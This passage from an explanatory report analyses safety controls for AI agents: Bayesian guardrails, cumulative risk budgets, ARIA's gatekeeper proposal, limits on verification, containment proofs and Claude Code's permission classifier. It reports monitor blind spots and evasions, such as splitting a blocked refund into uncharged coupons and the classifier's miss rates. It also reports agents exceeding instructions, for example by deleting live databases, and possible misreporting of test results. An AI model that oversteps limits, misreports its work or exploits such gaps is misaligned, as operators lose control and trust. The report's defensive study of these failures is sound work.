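This argument covers deception much better than ignorance. It does not cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or harm from people who misuse an honest Predictor. It also measures safety by what a good reasoner would conclude from the available data, which may not reveal a particular hazard. The paper gives requirements for the software that separates claims from facts, but no finished algorithm.

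The guardrail's threshold is also unusual because it limits how much an action can raise the *log-odds* of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), compared with abstaining. This comparison is sensible because harm that would have happened anyway shouldn't count against the action. But differences in log-odds measure relative changes. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail would block an action that raises the chance of harm from one in a billion to one in a million, which adds about 6.9, but permit one that raises it from 30% to 50%, which adds only about 0.85. An operator with a risk budget would therefore also need an absolute limit.

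*AI Safety* (2026) places Scientist AI within a wider set of controls that are only partly independent of it. That seems right, since a hazard missing from the training data could affect every prediction. LawZero, which is building Scientist AI, will spend its new C$300 million in funding on more researchers, computing capacity and a Berlin office, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. It started with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026).

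### How well current models forecast harm

Current language models can forecast the results of an action, though without weighing many theories. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested whether such forecasts help. Their agents worked without forecasts, with forecasts as optional advice, or with a gate that blocked an action if the forecast was bad. In the main tests, the same model was both agent and forecaster. The table shows scores out of 100 on digital office tasks.

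| Model | Safety, no forecast | Safety, advice | Safety, gate | Completion, no forecast | Completion, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The gate improved safety for all four models, while advice made two of them slightly less safe. A forecast helped more when the agent couldn't ignore it, which supports the basic idea of a shield. The gate was less useful in simulated household tasks, where the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini but fell for the other three models. The gate also used about six times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) on the office tasks and three times as many on the household tasks.

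The forecasts were weak at identifying risky actions. Because most actions were safe, a model could be accurate overall and still miss many of the risky ones, as in the bandit experiment. Forecasts also got worse when the models had to predict several steps ahead. Some safety gains remained even after the researchers corrupted the forecasts, so part of the benefit may come from making an agent reconsider, whatever the forecast contains.

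### From a limit per action to a total

Even a perfect forecast of each action doesn't limit the total risk. If an agent takes 10,000 independent actions, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of harm, the chance of at least one harm is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

The billing agent takes that many actions in five days, and a guardrail with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would permit all of them. The bandit experiment had the same problem. At C = 0.1, even a guardrail using the true theory could permit 25 choices with a 10% risk each, for a total risk of about 93%.

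A cumulative budget fixes this by adding up the risks. The chance of at least one harm is never more than the sum of the chances for each action, even if the actions aren't independent. With a total budget of 1%, the agent could take 1,000 actions, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of harm, before it had to stop or ask for approval. The risk counted for each action must be the probability of harm given everything that has happened so far. In the earlier example with a coin and two rooms, the harmful action would count as a 100% risk in whichever room the agent had entered, so a 50% budget would block it in both.

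An operator could use the Bayesian guardrail's estimates as the charges against the reserve budget. The total chance of harm would then be at most the budget plus δ, the chance that the estimates are too low at some point. To keep this total to 1 in 1,000, the operator might set the budget and δ to 1 in 2,000 each. With the bandit's 1,024 equally weighted theories, α would then have to be below about 1 in 2 million. Estimates that cautious would probably use up the budget very quickly.

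### Charging each action against a reserve

Chen bases a cumulative budget on insurance. The operator sets aside a reserve, and software outside the agent charges each action an amount meant to cover its possible loss. If the charge fits within what remains, the software deducts it and lets the action run. If it doesn't fit, the software replaces the action with a fixed safe default:

| Type of action | What happens if the charge doesn't fit |
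|---|---|
| Reading, adding data or making a small payment | No charge applies, so the action runs |
| Changing existing data | The software records the proposed change without making it |
| Deleting something for good | The software logs the request |
| Making a large payment | The software drafts it for a person to approve |
| Committing to something with an outsider | The software passes it to a person |

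The agent never holds the database password. It receives a token for one approved action, and the token becomes invalid if the database has changed since the software set the action's charge against the reserve. The software doesn't refund the charge if no loss follows, so the reserve only goes down. Two agents that share a reserve can't both spend the same part of it.

Chen tested this by replaying 360 sets of database actions that three language models had proposed. With a reserve of up to 5,250 units, the agents caused no loss. At 6,250, the average loss was $227, and no agent carried out a destructive action. At 6,500, 53% of the runs included a destructive action, and the average loss was $947. Without control, average losses ranged from $988 to $1,226, depending on the model.

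The jump happened because deleting a table used about 6,400 units of the budget. Once the agent had that many units, the budget allowed justified and disastrous deletions alike. A scope restriction that withheld the power to delete tables would have prevented both at any budget.

In a smaller live test, the models proposed actions on a real database. A reserve of 500 prevented the losses that occurred without controls in all 30 runs, although one run included a technical failure. After a proposal was first refused, the models made an average of 1.0 to 2.4 more proposals that required a charge, depending on the model and task. In five runs each with a reserve of 6,500, two of the three models always deleted a table that was still in use. The third deleted it in two runs and never proposed the deletion in the other three.

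### What the coverage bound assumes

Let Lₛ be the extra loss from action s compared with its safe default, and let cₛ be its charge. Chen's bound requires

Pr(Lₛ ≤ cₛ, given everything before s) ≥ 1 − εₛ for every action, and ε₁ + ε₂ + … ≤ ε.

Then, with probability at least 1 − ε, total losses never exceed total charges. The charges can't exceed the reserve, so in that case the losses can't either. The proof adds up the chances that each charge is too low.

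The condition on individual charges is the difficult one. If ε is 5% and an operator spreads it evenly over 10,000 actions, each charge must have at most a 1 in 200,000 chance of being too low. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 600,000 comparable actions without a shortfall, or 300 days of the billing agent's work. The actions would also have to remain comparable after an attacker had seen how the system responded. Chen's tests do not yet check this condition on held-out data.

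Even if the condition holds, the bound can fail to account for a catastrophe. Suppose a task has 100 actions, so that the loss from each may exceed its charge with a probability of up to 0.0005. One action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of bankrupting the company and otherwise causes no loss. A charge of zero satisfies the condition for that action, because 1 in 100,000 is below 0.0005. The bound allows a 5% chance that losses exceed the charges, and it does not limit how large those losses can be. The bound therefore suits frequent, moderate losses such as mistaken refunds. For a catastrophe, it is better to charge the probability itself against a separate and much smaller budget.

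The definition of Lₛ leaves another gap. For a small payment, the safe default is the payment itself, so the extra loss is zero by definition even if the company loses money. The system also keeps a separate count of what the agent reads but does not yet assign a loss to privacy breaches, so an agent could read the whole customer table without using any of the reserve.

### Harm from steps that are each harmless

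Chen found that an agent could exploit payments that required no charge to the reserve. A $500 refund required a charge of 675 units, which a reserve of 500 would not cover. Ten $50 coupons had the same total value but required no charge, so all ten went through.

The remedy was to price the total. For one customer within a set period, the charge became

1.5 × (total payments − $50),

with no charge below $50. The ten coupons then cost 675 units, the same as the refund. The software also had to price the whole set before issuing the first coupon, since otherwise the agent could have issued some of them before the reserve ran out. This works only if the software can tell that the payments belong together. An attacker might still spread them over several customer accounts or wait until the period ended.

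Marín and Chaudhary (2026) give a similar example in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*. One transfer of $4,800 looks normal, but five in a row to the same destination may be *structuring*, the crime of splitting a payment to avoid a reporting limit. Their proposed system, RiskGate, compares an agent's recent actions with known suspicious patterns and adds the result to its estimate of hidden risk. They have not yet measured how well it works. Pattern matching also works only if someone has already seen or imagined the pattern.

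A cumulative budget catches many small risks that add up, but it can miss steps that are dangerous only in combination. In the earlier example, an agent moves customer records into a temporary folder, which a nightly script then empties. Software that estimates each action's risk by its type may rate both steps as low-risk, but if it considers what will probably happen after the move, it rates the move as high-risk and the guardrail blocks it. Both the Bayesian guardrail and the reserve allow for this mathematically, because they can take the full history into account, but in practice it is hard to make a forecast that includes the script.

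Current forecasts often fall short of this. Zhao and colleagues verified forecasts for single actions in an isolated copy of the environment, then gave them to agents. The agents still broke safety rules later in their tasks. A correct forecast for one step doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it properly or that later steps will be safe.

Duffey proposes judging whole sequences of actions instead. A program would simulate many possible runs of an agent and permit a way of acting only if few runs broke a rule and the average loss in the worst runs stayed below a limit. This could catch the folder problem before the agent started work. But if the simulator left out the nightly script, the records would be safe at the end of every simulated run.

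## The gatekeeper proposal and the British Safeguarded AI programme

Guaranteed Safe AI aims to prove mathematically that an AI system's chance of causing harm stays below a stated limit, whereas a Bayesian guardrail estimates the chance of harm from each action. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed the approach in a 2024 paper. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) lists its three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The *specification* defines harm in terms of that model and limits its probability. The *verifier* checks that the system meets the specification in every situation the model covers.

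### The gatekeeper in ARIA's first plan

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of high-risk research, built a programme called Safeguarded AI around this idea. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, its first programme thesis, starts from the weakness of testing. Evaluators can try only a finite set of prompts, and finding no problem tells them little about the prompts they left out. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covers an infinite family of starting conditions:

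for every starting condition C in the family, P(harm | C) ≤ p.

Harm counts here only if it would not have happened if the AI system had done nothing. The Bayesian guardrail similarly compares acting with abstaining.

A *gatekeeper* would enforce this guarantee. It combines three AI components, each adapted from a leading general-purpose model. One helps experts write the world model and the specification. Another searches for a proof that the risk is within the limit. The third trains the system that will do the work and keeps that system simple enough to verify. People still have to audit the world model, because the proof holds only if that model is accurate.

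The thesis names electricity-grid balancing as a possible demonstration but contains no worked design, so the details here are illustrative. A grid operator has to match supply to demand from second to second. If supply falls short, the frequency of the current drops below its normal value (50 hertz in Britain). If it drops far enough, automatic relays cut off some customers to save the rest of the network. The AI system would decide which power stations and batteries to run. Its world model would cover how fast each one can change its output, how much power each line can carry, how wrong demand forecasts tend to be and how often equipment fails.

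The specification might limit the risk of blackouts that the existing control method would have avoided. If the operator accepts an average of 0.01 such blackouts a year and the AI system issues a new plan every ten minutes (52,560 a year), each plan can carry a risk of at most about 1 in 5 million.

A power grid fits most of Dalrymple's criteria for a first application. Engineers understand its physics and can measure its state, and the difficulty comes mainly from the number of components. Researchers can start with a small network and work up to a national one, comparing the results with those of existing controllers at each stage.

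### How a certificate works

The proof takes the form of a *certificate*, which may be hard to find but is easy to check. One kind assigns a score to every state of the system and has to meet three conditions:

- The score is never negative.
- It is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- On average, it does not rise from one step to the next.

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then no more than the score of the starting state.

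For example, suppose a grid keeps spare capacity in blocks. Each hour it loses one block with probability 0.1 or gains one with probability 0.9, and running out is unsafe. (A real grid could not keep adding blocks forever.) Give a state with k spare blocks the score (1/9)ᵏ. This equals 1 when no blocks are left, and the average score an hour later is

0.1 × (1/9)ᵏ⁻¹ + 0.9 × (1/9)ᵏ⁺¹ = (1/9)ᵏ,

so the score does not rise. A grid that starts with five spare blocks therefore has at most a (1/9)⁵ chance of ever running out, or about 1 in 59,000.

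Someone had to devise that score, but a short program can check it. In the gatekeeper, an AI model would search for a proof, and a small checker that engineers had already proved correct would accept or reject it, so nobody would have to trust the model.

Dalrymple also planned for the possibility that the proof's assumptions would fail after deployment. A runtime monitor would compare incoming measurements with the world model. If the gatekeeper could not verify the main controller's next action, a backup controller would take over, with poorer performance but a stronger guarantee. This design adds a proof to the Simplex architecture. For the grid, the backup might keep many more power stations in reserve, at a higher cost.

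Dalrymple also argued that rival developers and states could rationally agree to use advanced AI only inside systems with such guarantees. This would require the approach to produce adequate defences against rogue AI in under 15 years and to deliver more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime.

### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA had planned to give £18 million to one non-profit to develop the machine-learning components, but it cancelled the competition in late 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. Leading models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities without ARIA's help.

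ARIA then dropped a planned funding round for physical systems such as grids and turned to cybersecurity. Its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives a reason that directly concerns the gatekeeper. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way of giving people access to AI than a general-purpose chat service. That plan relied on the hypothesis that developers would not release high-risk models openly, which ARIA now considers false.

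Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as programme director. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the second thesis, from May 2026, confirms that the £18 million went to tooling. It also states that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "has become less likely", so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. Much of the technical design survives:

| Part of the plan | First thesis | Second thesis |
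|---|---|---|
| World models, specifications and certificates | Tools for verifying AI systems in physical settings | Kept and widened to software, hardware and scientific models |
| Machine-learning components of the gatekeeper | £18 million for one organisation | Cancelled |
| Main controller, runtime monitor and backup | Part of the general gatekeeper design | Kept as one possible application |
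| Demonstrations | Physical systems such as grids | Cybersecurity first, with grids still on the list |
| International agreement to use gatekeepers | A central aim | No longer the focus |

Much of the work now uses AI to produce verified software rather than to verify an AI agent before it acts. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, including one on containing AI agents. On its funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA invites more teams to build critical software with machine-checked proofs. A separate team of testers will then attack that software. HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, is a precedent. According to Ammann, its verified components withstood sustained attack on real systems, including a helicopter.

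ARIA stopped the machine-learning work before anyone had built the full gatekeeper system, so the central idea remains untested. The new focus has an advantage over a gatekeeper, which restrains an agent only if the agent's operator chooses to use it. A verified firewall around a water system can help against agents whose operators never agreed to any restrictions. However, the firewall protects only what is behind it, and the agent can still look for another target.

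### When the world model is wrong

Großmann objects that the guarantees hold only if the specification and the world model are right, and that an accurate world model is a lot to assume in an open and changing environment. Suppose the hourly chance of losing a block in the spare-capacity example is really 0.3, not 0.1. The checker still accepts the certificate, because it follows from the world model, but the true chance of running out is (3/7)⁵, or about 1.4%, roughly 850 times the certified limit.

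Leaving something out of a model can be worse than getting a number in it wrong. On 9 August 2019, Britain's grid operator was holding about 1,000 megawatts of backup, enough to cover the largest single loss it expected. Soon after a lightning strike, an offshore wind farm and a gas power station both lost output and many small generators disconnected. The combined losses exceeded the backup, and relays cut off about a million customers. Some trains also shut down because of how their software reacted to the low frequency, and some of those could not move until a technician arrived. A certificate that treated the losses as independent would have greatly understated the risk of the blackout, and a model that covered only the grid would have left out the effect on trains.

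Modellers can reduce this problem by being less precise. Both theses allow *Knightian uncertainty*, in which the modeller lists what could happen without giving each possibility a probability. In the example, the modeller could state only that the chance of losing a block is between 0.1 and 0.3. The certificate would then have to hold for the worst case, and the grid would need 13 spare blocks instead of 5 to get the same 1 in 59,000 guarantee. The extra idle power stations would cost the company money, which gives it a reason to claim a narrower range than the evidence supports.

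The runtime monitor is a second safeguard against errors in the model. If the grid loses 30 blocks in the first 100 hours and the model predicted about 10, the monitor can switch control to the backup. This works well for errors that show up often in the measurements. It would have given little warning of the 2019 blackout, because the harm followed the unexpected event within seconds.

Proofs that separate systems are safe may also not show that they are safe together. Suppose two companies each run a battery with a certified controller, and each certificate treats the rest of the grid as given. If both controllers respond to the same price by charging at once, they may overload a line that either could have used safely on its own. Großmann points out more generally that good behaviour by individual AI systems doesn't guarantee good behaviour by a group of them. Dalrymple listed as an open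 question how to build a safety proof for a whole system from proofs about its components.

How serious these problems are depends on the setting. A grid has a known layout, continuous measurements and decades of fault records. Großmann gives the contrasting example of an AI system that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds. The work is harmless as far as anyone knows, but it could become dangerous if a new pathogen turned out to rely on a similar interaction. An audit of the world model could not find this danger because nobody yet knows of such a pathogen.

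### Undecidability

Another group of objections would apply even if the world model were perfect. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argue that nobody can write a program that reliably recognises harmful programs. A journal published a version of the paper in 2021. The argument rests on the *halting problem*. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. The proof then takes four steps:

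1. Suppose a checker could always tell whether running a program would harm people.
2. Take any program T, and write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm only if T stops.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops. Turing showed that no program can always determine this, so the checker cannot exist.

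The argument also applies to the billing agent. A script could run a long calculation and then delete the customer table. No checker can correctly decide for every such script whether the deletion will ever happen.

But the result applies only to a checker that must be right about every program. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as stopping harmful programs and allowing all others. A gatekeeper doesn't need to meet the second condition. Turing's theorem doesn't rule out a gatekeeper that refuses whatever it fails to prove safe, including some harmless scripts, much as a cautious Bayesian guardrail does.

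Limiting the programs also makes them easier to check. If the company stops every script after ten minutes, a checker can find out whether the calculation finishes in time by running it for ten minutes in an isolated copy. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) similarly argues that if a neural network always finishes, whether it is aligned becomes decidable in principle, though still too slow to answer in practice. Approving a single grid controller doesn't require what *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) calls a "universal alignment verifier", an algorithm that gives the right answer about any program.

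Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can verify restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains. But they argue that such restrictions would defeat the purpose of a superintelligence, which people would want to use on problems such as epidemics and climate change. They may well be right about what people would want, but their theorem does not support that prediction.

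### Verification that would take too long

A computer may take too long to answer even a question that it can answer in principle. Großmann reports results by Agarwal (2026) on checking whether an AI system is aligned for every possible input. For feed-forward neural networks, which pass data through a fixed series of layers, this problem is *NP-hard*, which means that no known method is fast in every case and the time required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. For designs that can run any program, the problem is undecidable. An input of 266 bits has about as many possible values as the observable universe has atoms, and even a short email has more than a thousand bits.

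Agarwal also shows that a finite number of observations cannot, in general, certify behaviour over an unlimited range of inputs. An agent might behave well in every test and still misbehave when it reads one particular password. This is a good reason for the distrust of testing that Dalrymple started from, but it doesn't count against a proof that covers every input.

Großmann uses these results to argue that alignment is not solvable but acknowledges that they concern the worst case. A restricted system may still be easy to verify. In 2017, for example, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is hard in the worst case, but the same paper presented a tool that verified several properties of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Those networks had only 300 artificial neurons each, so this is weak evidence that a large language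 model with billions of parameters could be verified.

### Yao's alignment trap

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that as an AI system becomes more capable, the required level of safety eventually becomes impossible to verify. A more capable system can do more damage, so society gives it a smaller risk budget, accepting a lower chance of catastrophe. Yao expresses this by adapting the F–N curve, replacing the number of deaths with the damage a system could do. A more capable system is also harder to verify.

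The paper is an unrefereed preprint by a single author, who used language models to help develop the proofs. A formal check of the main theorems was still in progress when the paper appeared, so the individual steps need closer checking than those of an established result.

Yao proves that verification is hard by building an AI system from a logical formula with m true-or-false variables. The system acts safely when the formula is true and unsafely when it is false. For instance, "a or b or not c" is false for one of the eight combinations of values, so this system acts unsafely on 1 input in 8. Any such system is either safe on every input or unsafe on at least 1 in 2ᵐ. A fast way to verify an error rate below 1 in 2ᵐ could therefore also be used to check quickly whether any given formula is always true, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method for this exists.

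The proof is sound, but for a system with m input bits it covers only error rates below 1 in 2ᵐ. Yao states that high-impact systems need an error rate of one in a billion or less, and that this is within the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system. The proof implies something close to the opposite. Since 2³⁰ is more than a billion, the proof covers an error rate of one in a billion only for systems with 29 input bits or fewer, and a computer can try all the inputs of such a system, at most 537 million. The range shrinks as the number of input bits grows, and at 100 bits the proof covers only error rates below about 1 in 10³⁰.

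An operator who accepts an error rate of one in a billion could instead test the model on random inputs. About three billion tests in a row without a failure would give 95% confidence that the rate is no higher, however many possible inputs there are. The tests must resemble real use, so this method fails if an attacker chooses the inputs or if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Yao argues that highly capable systems would seek out their own worst cases. Even one dangerous input may then be too many, and the hardness result applies.

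The claim about shrinking risk also has two problems. Yao assumes that the accepted risk falls to zero, which requires the possible damage to grow without limit. If damage is measured in deaths, it cannot exceed the number of people alive, so the accepted risk levels off at a tiny but positive figure. Yao also assumes that the chance of catastrophe depends only on the model's error rate, but safeguards outside the model affect it too. If the billing agent has no password for the live database, the same rate of bad decisions leads to fewer lost records.

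Yao makes a further claim, which is unconvincing, that robustly safe systems have measure zero among neural networks of a common type, meaning that a randomly chosen network has zero probability of being one. The proof assumes that an arbitrarily small change can always make a safe network unsafe, but a network well inside the safety margin would stay inside it after a small enough change. In Yao's experiment, 0.372% of 50,000 random policies met a safety threshold, so safe policies were rare in that sample, but this is poor evidence that their share is zero.

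The worry is still reasonable, even without proof that it must come true, because more capable systems can do more damage and large neural networks are much harder to verify than small ones. Yao lists three ways forward, one of which is to limit systems' capability to a level at which verification remains feasible.

Ammann hopes that AI can do more of the work by searching for certificates that a small trusted program then checks. This helps only where a short certificate exists. Some systems of the kind Yao describes are probably safe but have no short proof of it, so designers would have to choose systems that have one. The work ARIA cancelled included training AI systems to be easy to verify, although the second thesis keeps research on certificates for neural networks.

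### Verifying the software around the model

Designers can avoid much of this difficulty by leaving the model out of the proof. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove properties of the *agentic framework*, the ordinary software that receives a model's output and carries out its actions. They assume the model could output any request. If the framework blocks every forbidden one, the guarantee doesn't depend on the model's training, intelligence or goals.

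The proof compares two descriptions of the framework. One is a simple set of rules that permits only safe effects, and the other describes how the software operates. Moon and Varshney show that the two start in matching states and that every step of the software matches a step the rules permit, so no sequence of requests can produce a forbidden effect. The undecidability results don't rule out this proof, because the verifier never has to predict the model's requests and the framework is small enough to analyse.

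Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a minimal framework, using an interface with only four kinds of action. They proved that an agent could read files only inside its workspace, call only approved tools and take only a limited number of steps. They tested the method on two agents, one that read files and one that retrieved documents to answer questions. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, and a separate program, Dafny, checked them. Each path through the software took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to verify.

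Moon and Varshney also added tests to the experiment to catch specifications that were too weak to be useful, but one specification passed them all even though part of it was empty. The agent had a kind of action that the standard template did not cover, and the language model left the matching field blank. The safety condition was then true only because it had nothing to apply to, just as "every email on this list went to an approved address" is true if no software ever adds emails to the list.

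The guarantee also requires the framework to be the agent's only way of affecting the outside world. A bug in the operating system could open another route. Moon and Varshney mention a Linux flaw that went unnoticed for nearly a decade, and they recommend running the verified framework inside a conventional sandbox as well.

Containment verification rules out a forbidden effect if its assumptions hold, whereas Guaranteed Safe AI produces a probability. An operator with a risk budget would still have to estimate the chance that the policy is incomplete or that the agent finds a way around the framework, and the proof doesn't help with that estimate.

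### Which harms a boundary can express

A rule at the boundary can refer to the type of action, its details and the recorded state of the system. Moon and Varshney list unauthorised network connections, theft of model weights, destructive file operations, irreversible payments and tampering with monitoring among the harms that such rules can prevent. Truthfulness, deception and manipulation fall outside, because they depend on what the agent's words mean. For the billing agent, the division might look like this:

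| Possible harm | Can a boundary rule prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Connecting to a server that isn't on the approved list | Yes, by checking the address |
| Paying out more than a daily limit | Yes, by keeping a running total |
| Deleting files outside the working folder | Yes, if deletion is a separate action |
| Mentioning a customer's private details in a progress report | Only in part, by limiting who receives reports |
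| Telling an employee that a failed test passed | No, because sending the message is permitted |
| Writing code with a hidden flaw that an employee later runs | No, because writing to that file is permitted |

The last row matters most for agents that write software. The agent doesn't have to cross the boundary itself if a person carries the harmful code across. Großmann describes a related problem in which hackers get stuck on unfamiliar software, and an AI system explains the software's design and helps them read its logs. Each answer is acceptable by itself, but together they make the attack possible. A rule about actions wouldn't detect this, since the AI system only answers questions.

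The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on how narrow the interface is. Moon and Varshney note that if one of the permitted actions is "run any shell command", the guarantee shrinks to whatever that command allows. The framework may still enforce its policy perfectly, but the policy excludes little. A useful proof would require the billing agent to have the same separate, narrow tools that would help a shield, instead of a command line.

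## Permission systems in deployed agents and proposals to make such limits law

Most coding agents on the market have a command line, because it lets them do almost any job on a computer. Their developers have to decide which commands an agent may run freely, and who or what checks the rest. They draw mainly on the principle of least privilege, which the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (1975). Saltzer and Schroeder argued that it limits the damage from an error or an attack and leaves fewer programs to investigate afterwards. They also wanted systems to refuse access unless a rule permits it, and to be easy enough to use that people apply the protections correctly.

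AI agents make least privilege harder to apply. The programmer of a payroll system can list the files it needs before it runs, but an agent chooses its own steps, so nobody knows exactly what it will need in advance. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested classifiers that predict which permissions a task requires. One withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Another withheld one in 11%, but it left more risk because it granted more permissions that the tasks didn't need.

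### A command's path through Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a useful example because Anthropic publishes error rates for its controls. When Anthropic published *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Claude Code asked the user before running most commands. It now usually sends them to a second AI model for approval instead. This "auto mode" became the default on paid individual and team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), newer versions start in auto mode on every plan.

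Suppose the billing agent is Claude Code in auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and later updates describe what happens to each action it proposes:

| Proposed action | What happens |
|---|---|
| Read a file or search the code | A built-in allow list permits it |
| Edit a file in the project folder | It goes ahead, because a person can review the change later |
| Run a command that matches a narrow user rule, such as a code formatter | The user's rule permits it |
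| Run any other command, fetch a web page or use an outside service | A classifier approves or blocks it |
| Send code or passwords to an outsider | The classifier should always block it |

Users and administrators can add rules that forbid an action outright. Auto mode ignores any "allow" rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, because under such a rule the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier.

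The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons through the case and makes the final decision. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous. It doesn't receive the contents of files and web pages either, since an attacker may have hidden instructions there.

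When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to take over the approvals. If there is nobody to ask, the software stops the agent.

Users can also run commands in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that the operating system enforces. The sandbox limits which folders a command can change and which servers it can contact, and the same limits apply to any program the command starts. The user gets a permission prompt if a command needs access beyond these limits. Anthropic found that the sandbox reduced prompts by 84% in its own use.

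Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands but not its file tools or its connections to outside services, according to Anthropic's documentation. To cover those as well, the operator has to put the whole agent in a container or virtual machine. Even then, an agent with network access may leak any data it can read.

Anthropic's cloud version of Claude Code applies least privilege more strictly. The user's real password for the code repository never enters the sandbox. A proxy outside the sandbox checks each request, for example to confirm that the agent is sending code only to its assigned branch, and then adds the password. The billing company could protect its live database the same way.

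### Approval by habit

Human approval protects a system only if people read the approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. Most prompts concern safe commands, so this rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

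These testers would also have added little to the classifier, since they refused only 6 of the 116 commands it missed. Using both would have cut the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%. If the testers had done as well on these commands as they did overall, the rate would have fallen to 9.5%. A person and a classifier can therefore share a weakness, much like the AI judges in Yang's experiment.

The testers may have been unusually careless because they were working in a test environment and had nothing of their own at risk. An engineer responsible for a live database would probably read more closely. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

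Many users avoid permission prompts by approving actions in advance. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules covered almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, call this gradual widening of permissions *scope creep*. They examined 21 agent products and found that only two had any way to narrow permissions again. They also describe how Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during development work in July 2025. Its sandbox settings had given it write access to live systems.

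Fewer and better prompts might help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for individual actions. They may reject many plans for reasons other than safety, but they are at least reading them. Wang and colleagues point to web browsers, where most people ignored security warnings until designers made them simpler and less frequent. The billing company could let its agent work freely on a copy of the software and require approval only when the changes are ready to go live.

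### Errors by the automatic check

Anthropic first tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by employees' agents, 52 real cases of agents dangerously exceeding their instructions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Attempts to send data out missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
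| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage greatly reduces interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. A request to tidy up a proposed code change, for instance, doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history. Wang and colleagues argue that better models can't fully solve this problem, because the user's request may not show whether they authorised the action. The classifier could refer unclear cases to the user, but that would bring back some of the prompts auto mode was meant to remove.

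Results vary widely with the test. The classifier missed 11% of the obvious commands in the tester study and 7% of a set of attacks from Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, after Anthropic had improved it in response to some of those attacks. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cleaning up old branches or cancelling a job. According to a summary in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped and blocked about 20% of the acceptable ones.

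The billing agent attempts something destructive ten times a year, so a 17% miss rate would mean 1.7 losses a year. To meet the budget of 0.001 losses a year, the other safeguards would have to stop all but about 1 in 1,700 of the attempts that the classifier missed. A 0.4% false-alarm rate on 2,000 actions a day would mean eight needless blocks a day, which is tolerable because the agent can usually find another way to continue.

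A classifier may also miss harm that the command's text doesn't reveal. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which auto mode approved the exact command the user had requested. In one, a deployment tool also overwrote source code, and in the other, a database update also deleted three tables.

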